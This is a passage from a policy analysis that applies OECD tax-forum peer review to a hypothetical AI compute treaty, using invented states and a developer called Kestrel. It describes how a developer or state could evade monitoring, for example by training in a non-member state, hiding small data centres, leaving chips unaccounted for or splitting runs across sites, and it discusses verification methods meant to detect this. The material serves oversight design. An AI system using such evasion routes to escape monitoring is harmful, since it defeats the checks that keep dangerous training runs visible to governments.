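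The tax forum has no equivalent of the third trigger. The trigger makes sense for an AI treaty because a regulator with enough inspectors for six data centres may not have enough for twelve. Sandholm could comply fully in 2031 and fall well short two years later because it had attracted more business, even if it hadn't weakened any of its rules.

If Sandholm passed the law quickly, it could itself request an in-depth review after a year of enforcement, and its data centre companies would presumably want it to.

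### A state that stays outside

Westholm does not sign the treaty. It offers developers cheap electricity and does not require reports or inspections. If Kestrel moves its next training run there, Sandholm loses a customer because it joined the treaty, and Norland knows even less than before.

The parties to the AI treaty could review non-members, as the tax forum does, including any state that has or is building a data centre above the limit. They would first invite Westholm to join and offer it help with inspections.

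Even if Westholm refused to take part, reviewers could learn a lot from outside. Westholm's laws are probably public. States that export advanced chips know what they have licensed for sale there. Satellite images can show large new buildings and power lines, and regulators in member states can ask their own developers where they rent computing. None of this would show exactly what a customer did with the chips, but a lack of any reporting duty would be enough for a rating of Non-Compliant.

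The rating would matter more if members attached consequences to it, as Trager and colleagues propose. They point out that the supply of specialised AI chips is highly concentrated. If the main suppliers were members, they could refuse to sell to Westholm until it had a satisfactory rating. That would be a serious threat because Westholm's business plan depends on new data centres.

Import restrictions would put pressure on the developers. Suppose Kestrel saves EUR 30 million by training in Westholm and earns EUR 400 million a year from customers in member states. If members refuse models trained in states with a failing rating, Kestrel would lose far more in sales than it saved by training there. The import rule would not affect a developer that sells only in Westholm and other non-members, although that developer would still need chips.

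Customs officers cannot stop a model at the border because it is a digital file, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could instead require a developer to prove where it trained a model before it sells access to it. For a model trained in Sandholm, the proof could be a copy of the report the developer filed under A.1, which Norland could check by sending an inquiry. A model trained in Westholm would have no such report, and nobody would be obliged to answer an inquiry about it.

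## Differences between tax and AI that limit the comparison

Norland could ask Sandholm about Kestrel only because Norland's regulator had found the invoices. If Kestrel had paid through a reseller and kept its model secret, Norland would have had nothing to ask about, and Sandholm could have earned a good rating by promptly answering everyone else. Tax reviewers can usually count on a dissatisfied partner to tell them when something has gone wrong. Their work is also easier because losses build up slowly, rules change slowly, havens depend on foreign business, and thousands of officials already know how to do the work. AI treaty reviewers would have much less of this help.

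### Who would notice a violation

A tax authority that has sent a request knows whether it received an answer. The OECD calls partners "uniquely placed to know" how well exchange works. AI reviewers could collect the same kind of evidence about inquiries, but not about unreported training runs, because a foreign office that has never heard of a run does not know that a report is missing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can show others its laws and even its enforcement record, but can hardly prove that it is not secretly acting against those laws. Sandholm could take assessors to all six of its large data centres and still not prove that it has no others.

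Physical traces could partly make up for the lack of a complaint. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily outsiders could find data centres of different sizes, measured in the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The last column of the table uses the same chip speed and 40% usage as the Kestrel example.

| Chips | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
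|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this is fairly reassuring, because the sites that are hardest to find would take years to reach it. But the results apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. They conclude that outsiders could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

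Counting chips is another substitute, because a country can't use more chips than it has. Suppose export records show that Sandholm has bought 60,000 advanced chips and inspectors find 57,000 of them. The missing 3,000 would take more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so Norland need not worry much about them.

Ten countries with 3,000 missing chips each should cause more concern. Together, the 30,000 chips could finish the training run in 96 days if developers become able to split training between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which Harack and colleagues assume as a deliberately pessimistic case. But a peer review examines one country at a time, and ten teams could each reasonably decide that a gap of 3,000 chips was too small to affect a rating.

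The world's accounts have larger gaps than Sandholm's. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave around a million unaccounted for.

### Recoverable and irreversible losses

If Sandholm takes two years to send the bank statements, Norland may lose the tax for the earliest years, but it can still pursue the builder for the rest. A review that finds the fault late still protects later revenue. Forum members have identified at least EUR 135 billion in additional revenue since 2009, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026). That figure covers automatic exchange as well as requests and doesn't measure the effect of the reviews, but it suggests that governments can recover a good deal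 of hidden tax years later.

Some AI failures would cause harm that could not be reversed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI among the risks that might lead states to cooperate. If a model trained in Sandholm helped someone make such a weapon, the committee could lower Sandholm's rating only after the damage had occurred.

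A check therefore has to come early enough for somebody to act on it. For the same reason, nuclear inspectors have to visit more often when a state would need less time to build a weapon. Kestrel's run took 200 days. Under the illustrative treaty's yearly inspections, it could have started the day after one visit and finished more than five months before the next. With 100,000 chips, it could have finished within a month.

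One solution is to require an authority to approve certain training runs before they start, as four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would do. Peers could then review how Sandholm's regulator handles applications, how often it refuses one and whether it has the expertise to do so. They would still be judging the system in retrospect, and a developer that never applied would not appear in the regulator's records.

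Many AI obligations do not involve this kind of danger, and peer review suits them better. If a public agency uses a biased system to assess benefit claims, the harm may be serious, but it builds up case by case, and the government can correct decisions and pay compensation.

The history of arms control supports the same conclusion. According to Harack and colleagues, governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification procedure partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. States might similarly accept peer review alone for AI duties where they could tolerate secret breaches, but probably not for a limit on the most powerful models.

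### Slow reviews and fast-changing models

AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis of past arms control inspections by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They say the procedures that the Chemical Weapons Convention introduced in 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons, by contrast, have not fundamentally changed.

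The forum's calendar suits tax better than AI. When Sandholm's tax review ends, around April 2028, its oldest evidence will be more than four years old, and AI could have gone through two to eight cycles. Monitoring every two years would shorten the delay, but one to four cycles would still pass between reports. Government practice can change even faster. American officials forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, and both were back within three weeks.

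The requirements would also become outdated. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a treaty's limit has to fall over time to keep covering the same danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list its ceiling as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the figure in the Kestrel example. A site with 1,000 chips, which looks much like any other commercial building, could exceed that ceiling after 29 days. The plan would therefore require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 chips.

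Experts disagree on how much computation an AI treaty should allow, and the ceilings in four of the proposals range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The Global Forum, by contrast, started with a standard that its members had already accepted, and it did not revise its terms of reference for five years. An AI treaty could let a technical committee propose a new limit every year, which would take effect unless enough parties objected. Governments might resist this because each reduction would bring more companies under the rules.

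The pace of AI is a bigger problem for rating models than for rating regulators, so reviewers could also concentrate on things that change more slowly. A test of one model may be useless a year later, but it will still matter whether inspectors can enter a data centre without notice, whether the regulator can hire engineers, and how long the regulator took to respond to the last change in the limit.

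### Pressure on powerful states

Poor tax ratings have had consequences mainly because countries with larger markets could hurt the jurisdictions that received them. *Coercion in international tax cooperation* (Hakelberg, 2016) tested this idea on OECD negotiations between 1996 and 2014. Tax havens lose business when they cooperate, and other countries find it politically difficult to compensate them. Hakelberg concludes that cooperation seems to require coercion by a great power, whose strength comes from the size of its internal market.

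Even Switzerland was vulnerable to American pressure, because its banks needed access to the American financial market and the country needed its largest banks. Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, argues that American law enforcement used this dependence when it threatened criminal indictments.

*The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* finds that the United States imposed automatic information exchange on tax havens without having to take part itself. The US threat of sanctions significantly reduced the assets foreigners held in havens compared with assets held elsewhere.

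An AI treaty would have to bind the great powers themselves. If one of them had the world's best AI companies and received a failing grade, another country could ban its models, but that country's own businesses would lose their best tools while competitors elsewhere kept them. The country would probably wait for the next review instead of imposing a ban.

The supply of chips offers some leverage. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them, and three companies produce the specialised memory. A refusal to sell would hurt Westholm, but Taiwan and the Netherlands seem much less likely to cut off the United States to enforce a peer review.

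Reviewers under an AI treaty would also have few peers to compare. The tax forum has rated well over a hundred jurisdictions and can look for precedents among them. If only two or three states host the largest training runs, each great power would help judge its main rival, and smaller states on the committee might hesitate to offend either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not demanded special inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

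Without outside pressure, the best hope is that the leading states want to know what their rivals are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could continue developing AI. Both might benefit from fewer surprises. But if the leader expected even a temporary advantage to become permanent, it would have little reason to warn its rival, and reviewers could not create the shared interest that such an agreement needs.

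Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the two governments agreed on AI safety discussions at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, but warns that disputes over access, verification and security could disrupt these talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited exchanges about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. Each side's officials would learn from these exchanges how the other side's testers work. The exchanges would not be a peer review, but officials would need this knowledge before they could sensibly conduct one.

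### Secrets and scarce assessors

The Global Forum protects taxpayers' files by having assessors do most of their work without seeing the letters countries exchange. AI reviewers would have to protect training methods, the models themselves and sometimes the locations of computers that an army relies on. An assessor from a rival state could do far more damage with these than with a taxpayer's bank statements.

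Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in 1963. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors were useful, but they might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. AI negotiators could make a similar bargain by excluding military data centres, and the Council of Europe's convention already leaves out national defence. Reviewers might then give Sandholm an excellent rating that did not cover its most dangerous computers.

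Confidential interviews and partly redacted inspection files may be enough to assess civilian regulators. Assessors can find out whether anyone inspected the data centre without seeing how Kestrel trains its models. They would need much more access to establish what the chips had computed, and governments and companies are most likely to refuse that access.

Finding people for this work would also be difficult. Tax assessors usually do the same job for their own government, but few governments have an official who has inspected a large data centre. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

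Secrecy could make recruitment even harder for a treaty organisation that would pay a fraction of what the industry does. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who see very sensitive material might have to avoid working for governments and major AI companies for several years afterwards.

A peer review could work with fewer of these specialists, because an experienced financial or nuclear regulator can tell whether an inspectorate is independent, keeps proper files and follows up on violations. Each team might need only one engineer to examine a sample of technical records. That would help small states contribute assessors, but the team would depend on that engineer's judgement.

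### Checking regulators and checking acts

Whether Sandholm has a working regulator is a different question from whether someone there carried out a particular prohibited training run, though the two are easy to confuse. A good regulator can miss a run, and a country with an ineffective regulator may have no developer capable of one.

Harack and colleagues distinguish indirect verification, in which outsiders check a state through its domestic institutions, from direct verification, in which they examine the activity itself. Peer review is indirect. Assessors who find that Sandholm carried out 7 of 18 required inspections learn a lot about its regulator, but they do not learn what happened in the data centres that nobody visited.

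Nuclear safeguards are a well-established form of direct verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that it also uses seals and cameras that never switch off, so it does not rely only on inspectors' visits. The forum's assessors spend a few days in Sandholm and have no cameras there afterwards. The safeguards also help trade, because a country can sell civilian nuclear technology with some assurance that the buyer will not use it for weapons.

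The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes how international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and check them for tampering. But a count would not reveal what the chips had been used for. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, whereas chemical weapons inspectors can look for sarin, which has no civilian use.

Technical verification is meant to fill this gap. Baker and colleagues describe six methods: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, and that several together would make cheating much harder.

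The most ambitious designs would let Kestrel show Norland whether a training run was legal without revealing how it trained the model. Harack and colleagues outline one. Equipment in the Sandholm data centre would create a coded fingerprint of Kestrel's records during training and send only the fingerprint to other parties. Kestrel would later load the full records into a second data centre, run by a neutral institution and inspected by both sides. Software there would confirm that the records matched the fingerprint, check them against the treaty's rules, report the result and delete the records.

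Nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, says that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey published a week later by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools are not ready for use. It argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

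| Method | Does the regulator work? | Did a prohibited run take place? | Could states use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Yes, this is its main purpose | Only if assessors happen to find evidence | Yes |
| International inspection | Partly, by comparing its findings with the regulator's | Sometimes, at sites that inspectors know about | Yes, for counting chips and checking records |
| Monitoring of chips | No | Yes, at monitored sites, if the equipment is secure | Not reliably |
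| Satellites and electricity data | No | No, but they can reveal large undeclared sites | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

### Combining the methods

Suppose an operator in Sandholm declares 3,000 chips at a site that draws a steady 12 MW. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 3,000 chips should need about 3 MW. The difference triggers an international inspection. The inspectors count 12,000 chips and find records of a large unreported run, so Norland now knows that a violation took place.

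Once inspectors had caught the operator, peer reviewers would find out why Sandholm's regulator had believed its declaration. Perhaps nobody compared the declaration with the electricity bill, or perhaps the law did not let officials see the bill. A new procedure would correct the first problem, but the second would require an act of parliament. Either change might prevent another violation. The reviewers could also check whether the regulator had accepted similar declarations from Sandholm's other data centres.

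Reviewers could also pass their findings to international inspectors. If reviewers found that Sandholm's regulator had skipped most of its inspections, international inspectors could visit the country more often until the regulator improved. A country with a strong regulator could have fewer routine visits but should always have some, since even a good regulator may come under pressure to overlook a project its government wants.

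### The case for peer review

Defenders of peer review can argue that governments are more likely to accept it than any other check. Harack and colleagues expect states under examination to prefer indirect verification because it keeps outsiders away from their most valuable secrets. A government that would never allow a rival's equipment inside its data centres might still let foreign officials read its laws, interview its regulator and sample its inspection reports. A treaty with these checks would be considerably better than one with no outside checks.

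Peer review can also help build the institutions it examines. According to the OECD, the Global Forum's training programme reached 20,062 officials in 2025, and its secretariat directly assisted more than 110 jurisdictions. A country that has just set up an AI regulator would need similar help. In arms control, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies support peaceful uses of the technologies they oversee. An AI body could similarly offer training and access to safe applications, which would give countries without large data centres a reason to join.

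Even with excellent monitoring equipment, a country would still need a good regulator. If a sensor detects an illegal run in Sandholm, an official there has to order the operator to stop, preserve the evidence and impose a penalty. Assessors have a reasonable chance of finding out whether that official is free to act or reports to a minister who owns shares in the data centre, which no sensor can establish.

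Reviews could also begin while engineers are still developing the monitoring equipment. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Peer reviewers could spend those years checking that each country had a register of chips, a law that gave inspectors access and staff who knew what to look for. Technical monitoring would also need most of these.

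A good rating could make other governments less careful. A minister in Norland who reads that Sandholm is Compliant may assume that nobody is breaking the treaty there. Reviewers should therefore state prominently in each report that the rating covers only the regulator, and give the number of chips in the country that are unaccounted for.
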